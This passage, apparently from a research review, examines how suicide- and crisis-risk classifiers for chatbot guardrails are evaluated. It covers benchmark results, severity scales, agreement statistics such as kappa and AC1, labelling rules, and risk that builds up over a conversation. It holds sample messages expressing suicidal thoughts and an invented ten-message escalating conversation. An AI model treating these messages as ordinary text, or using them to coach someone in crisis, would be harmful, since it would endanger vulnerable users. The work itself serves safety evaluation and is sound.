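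In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled each crisis in a Reddit post as ongoing or past, and chose "ongoing" when both applied. The dataset has 600 posts for testing and 420 for development, and covers seven types of crisis: passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts, self-harm, rape, sexual harassment, domestic violence and child abuse. Each type has an ongoing and a past label, which with "no crisis" makes 15 possible labels, and a post can have several.

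The annotators were two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral resident in clinical psychology and a clinical social worker. They labelled only what had happened to the person posting, so worry about a friend counts as no crisis. When a post was ambiguous, they left the label off. A guardrail trained on these labels would learn not to flag ambiguous posts, which makes sense for a benchmark of clear cases but is risky for a classifier, because people can die when it misses a crisis.

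Two annotators independently labelled the same items in three early rounds of 60 posts, and single annotators labelled the rest. A senior psychologist later reviewed 131 of the 600 test posts because their labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This review could correct annotators' mistakes only where the models disagreed with them. Mistakes shared by an annotator and the models were much more likely to remain, so the models' scores may be slightly too high.

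Byun and colleagues tested 15 language models. An exact match requires every label for a post to be right, including its timing.

| Model | Exact match | Macro-F1 | Posts with ongoing active suicidal thoughts found, of 54 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.822 | 0.775 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.765 | 0.718 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.728 | 0.670 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.663 | 0.554 | 30 |
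| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.483 | 44 |

A majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an exact match of 0.845. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the results for the two smallest models in the table are relevant to guardrails, which usually run on models no larger than these. Qwen3-8B missed 24 of the 54 posts by people with active suicidal thoughts. Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and it was wrong about a third of the posts it labelled as showing active suicidal thoughts.

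All 15 models had a lower F1 for past self-harm than for ongoing self-harm. GPT-5 scored 0.700 for past and 0.902 for ongoing, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.511 and 0.830. For rape, every model did better on past cases, so the models do not seem to have a general difficulty recognising when something is over. The test set has 30 labels for past self-harm and 74 for ongoing, but 62 for past rape and 11 for ongoing. The models did worse on whichever label was rarer, so rarity may explain much of the difference.

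The dataset has only 11 labels for past active suicidal thoughts and four for past passive ones, which is too few to show how well models recognise them. It is also unclear whether clinicians apply these labels consistently. In the last round with two annotators, their chance-corrected agreement was at least 0.92 for ongoing suicidal thoughts but about zero for past ones, though that may only reflect how seldom the past labels came up in 60 posts.

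A model can mistake a mention of self-harm for a crisis. In one long post about anxiety brought on by medication, the writer briefly recalled having been afraid of harming themselves. The clinicians chose "no crisis", but GPT and Claude both chose past self-harm.

### A four-level scale of severity

Krishnan and colleagues studied severity among posts that were already about suicide. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist graded the severity of each on a four-level scale. The table gives the response that each level calls for and the F1 scores of OpenAI's moderation endpoint and of Claude Haiku 4.5 with a clinically worded prompt. The values 0.28 and 0.32 are derived from the published averages.

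| Level | What the post contains | Response | Posts | F1, OpenAI moderation | F1, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no clear risk to the writer | Make resources available | 127 | 0.415 | 0.786 |
| Ideation | Passive suicidal thoughts or significant distress, without a plan | Engage directly and plan for safety | 54 | 0.175 | 0.32 |
| Behavior | Active thoughts with signs such as considering a method | Evaluate promptly | 123 | 0.28 | 0.467 |
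| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a farewell or an immediate plan | Treat as an emergency | 212 | 0.712 | 0.676 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For high-risk F1, Krishnan and colleagues merge Indicator with Ideation and Behavior with Attempt, then calculate one F1 for finding the more severe group. Their macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the four levels, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts.

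The moderation endpoint reached a high-risk F1 of 0.860 but a macro-F1 of 0.395. It graded 69 of 123 Behavior posts and 21 of 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. Merging the levels hides most of these errors, because a Behavior post graded as Attempt is still in the more severe group. An operator who relied on the four grades would treat many people as emergencies when they needed a prompt evaluation or a supportive conversation.

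The 0.860 is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that called every post severe would have a high-risk F1 of 0.787. About 65% of the posts belong to the more severe group, so that classifier would have a precision of 0.65 and a sensitivity of 1. Several of the prompted language models scored below 0.787, including GPT-4o at 0.724. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.562, but its high-risk F1 of 0.836 was lower than the moderation endpoint's. Which system looks better depends on whether the operator needs two groups or four levels.

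All the posts came from a crisis forum, so neither measure shows how well a system would find people at risk among ordinary users. A second set of 405 sentences, which a clinician wrote for the study, includes ordinary remarks such as "My shoes are tied." On this set, the endpoint's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.879. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to the endpoint rating less severe sentences too high. It must also have missed some severe ones, because calling every sentence severe would give an F1 of 0.5.

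### Scores that count how far off a grade is

F1 counts all wrong grades equally, while ordinal measures account for how far a grade is from the correct one. If a post describes an imminent attempt, grading it as Behavior may still lead to a prompt evaluation, but grading it as Indicator leads only to a list of resources.

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of levels by which the grades are wrong. It was 0.680 for the moderation endpoint and 0.537 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adjacent accuracy is the share of grades that are at most one level off. Llama 3.3 70B did best on this measure, at 0.928, although fewer than half of its grades were exactly right. But adjacent accuracy is easy to inflate on a four-level scale. A classifier that graded every post as Behavior would score 0.754 on this dataset.

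Quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for this. Each wrong grade incurs a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the right one, so errors of one, two and three levels cost 1, 4 and 9. The total is then compared with the penalty expected by chance, given how often the classifier and the psychiatrist each use each level:

kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect grading and 0 for a classifier that always gives the same grade. The moderation endpoint scored 0.604 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.696. The researchers then set some posts aside as examples and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the remaining 452. Showing it a few dozen examples raised its kappa from 0.698 to 0.769 but hardly changed its macro-F1, which means that its mistakes became smaller but it did not get much better at grading the rarer levels.

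Kappa still penalizes an overestimate as much as an underestimate of the same size, although how much harm each does depends on the safety measure. An operator should therefore also report how many people each system graded too low and how many too high.

### One psychiatrist's scale, labels and prompt

The comparison between the moderation endpoint and the clinical prompt favours the prompt because Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, wrote the scale and the prompt and labelled all 516 posts. He wrote the scale and prompt before labelling anything, so he could not adjust the prompt to fit the labels. But a model that follows his prompt is still likely to agree with his judgements, and a higher score shows only closer agreement with them.

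Two psychiatrists from Kim's department checked a random sample of 20 posts without training on the scale, and Kim graded the sample again. Each pair of gradings differed on two or three posts, never by more than one level, with a quadratic-weighted kappa between 0.938 and 0.957. This is good evidence that other psychiatrists can understand the scale, but weak evidence about Ideation, the hardest level, because a random sample of 20 would contain only about two Ideation posts.

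The experiment also changed both the model and the use of definitions at once. The researchers converted the moderation endpoint's scores into four levels using hand-set thresholds, and compared the result with a general-purpose language model that had received definitions of the levels. The gap of 0.167 in macro-F1 is too large to be sampling noise, but it could come from either change or both. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the same models with a prompt that named the clinical scale without defining its levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores differed by only about 0.02 across three clinical prompts, so the exact wording of a detailed prompt seems to matter little.

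Their conclusion that the endpoint is unsuitable for grading severity is based on the endpoint's own errors, so it does not depend on the prompt's advantage. The endpoint puts more than half of the Behavior posts in the top level, which is far too many. A second team of clinicians would need to write its own scale and label the posts independently to test the claim that clinical wording closes the gap.

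### Where scales draw the line

Results from different datasets are hard to compare because researchers divide the same range of severity at different points. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem et al., 2026) used calls to Lebanon's national suicide helpline, where operators had recorded the five levels of suicidal thoughts in the C-SSRS. The table shows where each level falls in three datasets.

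| C-SSRS level | Byun and colleagues | Krishnan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Passive | Ideation | At-risk |
| 2. Thoughts of suicide without a method | Passive | Ideation | At-risk |
| 3. A method, but no intention of acting | Passive or active | Behavior | High-risk |
| 4. Some intention of acting | Active | Behavior | High-risk |
| 5. A plan and some intention of acting | Active | Behavior, or Attempt if imminent | High-risk |

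The third level causes the most problems. Byun and colleagues assign it to passive thoughts, but their definition of active thoughts includes any mention of a method. Krishnan and colleagues' use of the word "behavior" is also misleading, since the C-SSRS does not count only thinking about a method as behaviour. Datasets can also define the same level names differently. The instructions for grading Reddit users in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) count preoccupation with the loss of a job or a relationship as "ideation", so a user could receive that label without having thought about suicide.

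A more serious problem is that the top level of Krishnan and colleagues' scale combines past and imminent suicide attempts. Read literally, it groups someone who tells a chatbot about an attempt years ago with someone who is about to make one. Even a perfect score on this scale would not show that a classifier can distinguish a past attempt from a current emergency.

Lower severity appears to be harder to recognise than higher severity. Ma and colleagues' best macro-F1 was 0.850 for high-risk calls but 0.760 for at-risk calls, though with only 60 and 75 test calls, a single call could shift the score by one or two points. Ideation was the hardest level for every method that Krishnan and colleagues tested, but their definition of it also covers significant distress, which is difficult to separate from ordinary unhappiness. The best models did much better on ongoing passive thoughts in CRADLE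 Bench, with F1 scores up to 0.882, so lower severity is not always this hard to recognise.

### One topic, many levels in a long conversation

These distinctions matter more in a long conversation, because the same topic can come up repeatedly while the danger changes. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about their past suicide attempt in message 5 and their worry about a friend in message 20. In message 40 they say they wish they could fall asleep and not wake up, and in message 60 they say they have a plan to end their life on Friday.

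A topic detector flags all four messages. If the operator responds to every flag, the user will have seen the same crisis line number three times before announcing the plan, and may have stopped reading it. If the operator suppresses repeated flags, the plan gets no response. A classifier that detects a current crisis would not flag the first two messages, but it might give the wish and the plan the same label, and only a graded rating would show that the danger had risen.

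Over-grading can also hide a rise in severity. On Krishnan and colleagues' posts, the moderation endpoint gave the top grade, Attempt, to 39% of Ideation posts and 56% of Behavior posts. If it graded message 40 as Attempt, it could not grade message 60 any higher.

Some operators can respond to a mention of suicide without treating it as an emergency. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health chatbot, does this. After a historical mention of suicide, a classifier independent of the chatbot can display a banner with crisis resources while the chatbot continues the conversation. This approach works only when the response is as mild as a banner.

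In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) labelled every user message in 960 simulated 20-turn conversations as no risk, early signs, suicidal thought, suicidal planning or suicidal action. These labels make it possible to track risk from message to message, but a language model, GPT-5.4, assigned them. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions of the levels agreed with the one for "early signs", the level at which a classifier would first have to detect risk.

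## When clinicians disagree about risk

Experts who disagree about what counts as an early sign of risk will label some messages differently. A classifier's score then depends partly on whose labels researchers use and how they combine them. Papers usually report agreement between annotators as a single number, but common statistics can give very different numbers for the same labels, especially when risk is rare.

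### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 messages and flag those that call for a response.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A does not flag | 16 | 944 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of messages that both clinicians label the same way, here 968 of 1,000, or 96.8%. Nearly all of this agreement comes from messages that neither clinician flagged. Two people who each flagged 40 messages at random would still agree on about 92% of the 1,000.

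Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each clinician flags 4% of the messages. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of messages and neither would flag 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the agreement expected by chance is 92.32%. Kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the clinicians close:

kappa = (0.968 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232) = 0.58

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The clinicians disagree on 3.2% of messages, and chance would produce about 7.68%, so alpha is also 0.58. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, even if some label only part of the data.

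Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative, because kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost everything. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two annotators, the estimate is twice the share of messages flagged times the share not flagged, or 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768:

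AC1 = (0.968 − 0.0768) ÷ (1 − 0.0768) = 0.97

The two formulas define chance agreement differently. Kappa uses the agreement expected from two annotators who choose independently on every message. Gwet assumes that annotators guess on some messages and are certain about the rest, and treats an even split between flagged and unflagged messages as a hint of guessing. Gwet's formula therefore attributes very little agreement to chance when flags are rare. This has some appeal for chatbot messages, because two clinicians who both leave a recipe request unflagged have not agreed by luck.

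In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that Gwet's formula for chance agreement gives the chance that two independent annotators would disagree. As a result, if flags become rarer while raw agreement stays the same, AC1 rises, whereas kappa falls. AC1 can also be high when the annotators' choices are unrelated. The table applies both formulas to three pairs of annotators.

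| Pair of annotators | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each flags half the messages, and they disagree on 32 of 1,000 | 96.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Each flags 4%, and they disagree on 32 of 1,000 | 96.8% | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Each flags 4% at random | 92.3% | 0 | 0.92 |

An AC1 of 0.92 for random flagging is a strong reason not to rely on AC1 alone when risk is rare. Papers often describe agreement in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the top three bands as almost perfect (above 0.80), substantial (above 0.60) and moderate (above 0.40). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, and Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to AC1. If the bands were applied to both statistics, the clinicians' agreement in the example would be moderate by kappa and almost perfect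 by AC1.

Agreement on flagged messages is a more useful figure for a guardrail classifier. Each clinician flagged 40 messages, and 24 of those were the same, so when one flags a message, the other does too 60% of the time. For unflagged messages, the figure is 98%. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) recommends this calculation when a researcher wants to know the agreement on positive and negative labels separately. Published datasets can have the same gap between raw and corrected agreement. MindGuard's annotators were unanimous on 94.4% of messages, but their alpha was 0.57.

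Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. OpenAI reports 71–77% agreement among its clinicians on whether replies were desirable, and describes this as "fair". It does not report what share of replies they judged undesirable. If the share was half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54; if it was a fifth, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

### Five psychologists and 662 conversations

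In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, researchers at the health company Sword Health measured agreement between clinicians on both individual messages and whole conversations. Five licensed psychologists, each with a doctorate and at least six years of clinical practice, labelled 662 simulated conversations in which one language model played a patient and another replied. They labelled each patient message as safe, self-harm risk or harm-to-others risk. They were instructed to prioritise safety if a message was ambiguous.

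The 200 patient profiles are based on Reddit posts in CRADLE Bench. These posts describe people who have been harmed, so for the harm-to-others cases, a language model rewrote them from the viewpoint of someone who intends to hurt another person. All five psychologists labelled the conversations for 60 of the profiles, and three of the five labelled the conversations for each of the other 140.

| Agreement between psychologists | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
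|---|---:|---:|
| Per conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Per message | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The psychologists agreed less about messages than about conversations when agreement was measured by alpha, but more when it was measured by AC1, which rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The researchers attribute the gap between the two measures at message level largely to the large number of safe messages. At least one psychologist saw risk in 499 of the 662 conversations, but most individual messages were safe, and Vach and Gerke show that AC1 tends to rise when one category is much more common than the other. The increase in AC1 is therefore no evidence that messages were easier to judge. The rarity of risky messages may also explain some of the fall in alpha. But the psychologists did have a harder task at message level, because they had to agree on which messages showed the risk as well as on whether there was any,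 and they often differed about where it began.

In 73 of the 499 conversations (15%), only one psychologist saw risk, and in the rest at least two did. The conversations are not fully independent. They come from 200 profiles, and many share an opening with another conversation because the researchers continued the same conversation with and without their safety system. The confidence intervals, such as 0.57 to 0.64 for alpha per message, may therefore be too narrow.

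### The labelling rule and the score

When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for turning several labels into one. The Sword Health researchers decided in advance to count a message as risky if at least one psychologist saw risk in it, and a conversation as risky if it contained such a message. They argue that missing a crisis can lead to a death, while a false alarm usually does far less harm.

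They used these labels to test a system in which a small classifier checks every message. A larger language model reviews the messages that the classifier flags and can remove the flag. On 400 conversations, the system had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. The researchers then rescored the same output with a majority rule, which counts a message as risky only if more than half of the psychologists who labelled it saw risk. The F1 score hardly changed for self-harm (from 0.95 to 0.99) but changed a lot for harm to others.

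| Harm to others | Any psychologist | Majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The published rates imply that the system flagged roughly 125 conversations for harm to others. About 105 of those flags were correct under the "any psychologist" rule, but only about 70 were correct under the majority rule. The change of rule alone turned about 35 correct flags into false alarms. A stricter rule removes positive cases from the reference standard and adds none, so the precision of a fixed set of flags can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. Sensitivity can rise or fall, and here it rose, probably because the remaining cases were more obvious.

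The psychologists disagreed mainly about threats to others, and less about self-harm. The researchers suggest that it is hard to judge whether a threat is specific enough to act on. The rewritten profiles may have made this harder, since the source posts gave the model little information about how people express such threats.

Another drawback of the "any psychologist" rule is that its labels depend on how many people read each message. Suppose one psychologist in five would flag a message. The chance that at least one annotator flags it is 49% with three independent annotators and 67% with five. Under a majority rule, the chance that the message is labelled risky is 10% with three and 6% with five. In the Sword Health study, conversations read by all five psychologists were therefore more likely to count as risky than equally ambiguous ones read by three. The psychologists also had instructions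 to prioritise safety when in doubt, so the rule made already cautious labels more cautious.

An operator should choose the rule according to what a flag triggers. If the chatbot only asks a gentle question, one psychologist's concern may be reason enough. If the flag could lead to a police referral, it matters a great deal that, in nearly half of the conversations the system flagged for harm to others, most psychologists did not see such a risk. Evaluators can report the score under both rules without collecting more labels.

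### Crowd workers, students and psychiatrists

In social media datasets, agreement about risk varies with who the annotators are. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) had four specialists in suicide risk grade 245 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch as no, low, moderate or severe risk. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, graded the same people and others. Alpha averaged 0.81 across pairs of specialists and was 0.55 for the crowd. The table compares the two groups' combined grades.

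| Specialists' grade | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 | 115 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 44 |

The two groups gave the same grade to 123 people, almost exactly half. The crowd's grade was higher than the specialists' for 84 people and lower for 38. Shing and colleagues consider it better to err on the side of caution if a person then reviews each case. But the crowd graded 96 people as severe, and the specialists agreed on only 34 of them. A classifier that reproduced the crowd's grades perfectly would therefore have a precision of 0.35 for severe risk when measured against the specialists' grades.

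*CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that nevertheless used crowd grades from this dataset for both training and testing. The organisers expected the specialists' grades to be closer to the truth, but they wanted the training and test labels to match, and new crowd grades would be much easier to obtain if they repeated the competition. In the task of grading people from their r/SuicideWatch posts, the winning entry had a macro-F1 of 0.481 against the crowd grades, and the best unofficial run reached 0.533. On the 245 people whom both groups graded, the crowd had a macro-F1 of only 0.505 against the specialists, so an entry that matched the crowd perfectly would probably have scored only about 0.5 against the specialists.

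Training and clear definitions can improve agreement. Two of Shing and colleagues' specialists had detailed instructions that listed risk factors, such as feeling like a burden, access to lethal means and previous suicide attempts. Their alpha was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the two who had only the definitions of the four grades. With two people in each group, the difference might reflect the individuals rather than the instructions.

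*PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) provides clearer evidence. Three final-year psychology students sorted Chinese posts and counselling messages into 11 categories, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57 in three trial batches. The team then discussed the disagreements and revised the categories, and kappa rose to between 0.74 and 0.82 in the next five batches. The students also had more practice by then, so the revised categories may not explain all of the improvement. In the main round, the researchers returned any batch with a kappa below 0.6 to the students for revision, which guarantees a minimum level of agreement in the finished dataset but makes the final figure less informative.

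Even psychiatrists who use a clinical scale find some cases difficult. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021), four practising psychiatrists labelled Reddit users and their posts with an adapted version of the C-SSRS. Their agreement on posts was 0.76 among all four and averaged 0.83 across pairs. The paper gives it as 0.88, which is the agreement between the pair who agreed most.

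The adapted scale had a category called "suicide indication" for people who mentioned risk factors, such as a divorce or a relative's suicide, without expressing a wish to harm themselves. The psychiatrists disagreed so much about these people's posts that Gaur and colleagues removed all 52 users in the category, leaving 448 of the original 500. Testing a classifier on the remaining users does not show how it handles people who may be at risk but have not said so, although a guardrail classifier would routinely have to assess such people.

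### The case for removing disagreement

Many dataset builders treat disagreement as error. They assume that each message has one correct label, so an annotator who chooses another has misread the message, misunderstood the instructions or lacks training. The results from *PsyGUARD* and the gap between crowd workers and specialists partly support this view. If revising the categories can raise kappa from about 0.55 to nearly 0.8, much of the original disagreement was probably about what the categories meant rather than about the people who wrote the messages.

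The argument for voting also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they do, and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three clinicians and 94% with five. Shing and colleagues used a more refined method, the Dawid–Skene model. It estimates how often each annotator confuses one grade with another, then revises its estimate of the true grades, giving more weight to annotators who appear more reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Like a vote, it assumes that a true grade exists.

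It is doubtful that clinicians' errors are independent in the cases that matter most, because clinicians with similar training are likely to miss the same things. If a user disguises a disclosure as a joke and only one clinician in five recognises it, a majority vote discards the one correct label. Sending labels back to annotators until they agree has a similar weakness, since they can agree by adopting the same mistaken convention.

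Some researchers go further and leave out the messages on which annotators disagree. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017) had five crowd workers label each of 2,000 tweets that matched phrases related to suicide or distress. Workers labeled each tweet as suicidal thoughts, support or information, a reaction to news or fiction, or another use of the words. All five agreed on only 415 tweets (21%), compared with 65% for five workers in an earlier study of tweets about jobs.

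Two of the researchers then labelled the other 1,585 tweets and agreed on 1,042 of them, with a kappa of 0.52. The classifier trained on the 1,457 tweets that had a unanimous label from either the workers or the experts got the best cross-validation score. Liu and colleagues conclude that unanimous labels are the best to train on. But in cross-validation this classifier was not tested on any of the 543 most contested tweets, while some of the others were, so it may have scored higher because its test was easier. To settle the question, the researchers would need to test every classifier on the same set of tweets, including contested ones.

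### The case for keeping it

The opposing argument is that some messages have no single correct label that a reader could find. One of the tweets in Liu and colleagues' study includes the words "I honestly don't know why I even bother anymore". Two of the workers labeled it "suicidal thoughts" and three labeled it "other", and the two experts also split, one choosing each label. The words could come from someone who is suicidal or merely annoyed. A clinician in the room would ask, but an annotator can't, and more training will not supply the missing information.

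If a risk label records whether a message calls for a response, it depends on what a clinician should do with the information available. Two competent clinicians can agree that a message is ambiguous and still differ about whether the ambiguity is reason enough to ask the writer about suicide. The writer was in fact either suicidal or not, but that doesn't justify a single label, because the text may not reveal which. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes disagreement as an inherent feature of assessing risk in conversations rather than a flaw in its method.

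Keeping the disagreement also gives an operator more information. The case for a strong response is much better when all five clinicians flag a message than when only two do, but a majority vote labels the second message safe. Soft labels record the share of clinicians who saw risk, so the second message gets a label of 0.4 instead of 0.

The effect on a classifier's score can be large. Suppose researchers compare two classifiers on this message, penalising each by the squared difference between its output and the label.

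| | Penalty with soft label (0.4) | Penalty with majority label (0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier gives a risk score of 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Classifier gives a risk score of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Scoring against the majority label favors the classifier that is confident nothing is wrong, even though two of the five clinicians were worried. Training on such labels would teach a classifier to dismiss ambiguous messages.

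Soft labels have their own problems. If two of five annotators see risk in a message, its label is 0.4, but the share among hundreds of similar clinicians might be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The label also mixes ambiguity in the message with differences between annotators. A clinician who flags almost everything raises the labels of the messages they read, which makes labels harder to compare when different people read different messages. The operator must also decide at what score the chatbot should act.

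Researchers can handle disagreement between annotators by keeping each person's labels and scoring the classifier against each annotator separately. If its sensitivity is 0.9 against four clinicians and 0.5 against the fifth, the average hides a gap that an operator would want to investigate. Researchers can also use a statistical model to estimate each annotator's general tendency. The Sword Health researchers did this for ratings of how well the chatbot responded to risk, on which the psychologists agreed less (alpha = 0.43). For risk detection, however, they combined the labels into a single verdict, so their main detection scores do not reflect the disagreement they consider inherent.

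Both arguments are partly right because they apply to different disagreements. When clinicians interpret a category differently, the researchers should clarify it, as Qiu and colleagues did. When clinicians agree on what the categories mean but still label a message differently, voting discards useful information. Asking the same clinicians to relabel some messages after a few weeks would help distinguish errors from differences in judgement. A clinician who reverses their own label was probably guessing or careless, while one who repeats it has a stable view.

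### Human agreement as a limit on scores

A classifier can score higher than the level of agreement between humans, although people often treat that level as the upper limit. In the example with 1,000 messages, scoring clinician B's flags against clinician A's gives a precision, sensitivity and F1 of 0.60. A classifier with an F1 of 0.60 against A therefore agrees with A as well as B does.

How much higher a classifier can score depends on why the clinicians disagree. Suppose that all their disagreement is error and that 40 messages are truly risky. If each clinician independently finds 31 of them and wrongly flags nine others, both will flag about 24 of the same messages and each will flag about 16 alone, as in the example. A perfect classifier would flag all 40 risky messages, but only 31 would match clinician A's flags, so its F1 against A would be 31/40, or about 0.78. A classifier that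 scored 0.90 against A would have to reproduce some of A's mistakes.

If the disagreement is a matter of judgement, there is no set of 40 truly risky messages and no perfect classifier to compare with. A score of 0.90 against A would then mean that the classifier has learned A's threshold for concern, which another clinician might not share. On either interpretation, higher scores beyond a certain point no longer show that a classifier is better at recognising risk.

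The limit is higher when the reference standard combines many clinicians, because their individual errors partly cancel out. In Shing and colleagues' study, the two specialists with detailed instructions had a macro-F1 of 0.84 against the consensus of all four specialists, and the two with short instructions had 0.72. Both figures are probably too high, because each pair had helped to form the consensus, an advantage a classifier does not have. For a fair comparison, researchers can score each clinician and the classifier against the consensus of the other clinicians.

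Disagreement between clinicians does not explain every classifier error. Suppose two classifiers each find 24 of the 40 messages that clinician A flagged and raise 16 false alarms, so both have an F1 of 0.60 against A's labels. The first finds all 24 messages that both clinicians flagged and misses the 16 that only A flagged. The second finds those 16 but misses 16 of the 24 that both flagged, which is two thirds of the clearest cases. Researchers who keep each clinician's labels can report sensitivity separately for the messages that every clinician flagged, where a miss is hardest to defend.

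## How risk builds up over messages and over conversations

Cumulative risk is visible only to someone who reads the whole conversation. To test a classifier on it, researchers need to define it precisely enough to decide which conversations have it.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, offer a definition with three conditions. They devised it mainly for users who try to extract forbidden information from a chatbot in small steps, but it also fits conversations with people in distress:

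1. The reference standard labels the conversation as a whole risky.
2. A classifier that reads each message alone scores every message below its threshold.
3. A scorer that also reads the earlier messages reaches its own threshold at least once.

If g(mᵢ) is the score of message i alone, with threshold τ, and G(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁) is its score in the light of the earlier messages, with threshold θ, then conditions 2 and 3 are:

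highest g(mᵢ) < τ

highest G(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

Condition 3 excludes people who are in danger but never hint at it, since no classifier could find them from the text. Mishra and colleagues require only that some suitable scorer exists. This is too weak, because a scorer that flagged every conversation would qualify. A useful version would also require the scorer to leave most safe conversations unflagged.

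A message-level classifier can meet condition 3 if it reads the history, as the MindGuard classifiers do.

### Ten messages from one evening

The following conversation is invented, and so are the scores. The table leaves out the chatbot's replies. Both thresholds are 0.5.

| | User's message | Score alone | Score with history |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | "Can you help me write an email asking for next week off?" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
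| 2 | "Nothing's wrong. I've just been worn out since the divorce." | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 3 | "I'm awake most nights, going over everything I got wrong." | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | "My sister rang again and I let it ring. I can't keep pretending to be fine." | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 | "She has enough to deal with. I'm one more thing on her list." | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 6 | "How do I cancel a phone contract early?" | 0.01 | 0.46 |
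| 7 | "If someone else had to take over my bills, what would they need to know?" | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 8 | "Can I put the car in my sister's name without telling her first?" | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 9 | "I feel calm tonight, for the first time in months." | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 10 | "Forget the email. I won't need the week off." | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Someone moving abroad might send messages 6 to 8, and someone recovering might send message 9. These messages are worrying because they follow signs of withdrawal and of feeling like a burden. Message 10 scores only 0.02 on its own, but it may be the most alarming to a reader who remembers message 1.

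Whether this conversation shows cumulative risk depends on the classifier as well as the user. If the operator lowered the threshold for single messages to 0.25, the classifier would flag message 5, and the conversation would no longer meet the definition. The operator would also flag many other people who feel they are a burden to a relative. Two research teams that select "cumulative" conversations with different classifiers may therefore build different test sets, and each set will be hardest for the classifier used to select it.

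Clinicians may also disagree about the onset, the first message at which the conversation calls for a safety response. One might want the chatbot to ask about suicide after message 5, and another only after message 7. Whether a warning counts as timely depends on which message is used as the onset.

### Five ways that risk can depend on history

Gradual escalation is only one of the patterns that a classifier can miss if it reads messages one at a time.

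| Pattern | Invented example | What reveals the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | A user is happily planning a party, takes a phone call and writes "Cancel it all. There's no point." | The contrast with the messages just before |
| Gradual escalation | The ten messages above | The direction of many messages |
| Repetition | A user writes "I'm so tired of all this" nine times between midnight and four | The number and timing of similar messages |
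| Changed meaning | A user mentions wanting to die and, 30 messages later, asks how to end a letter to their parents | One earlier message |
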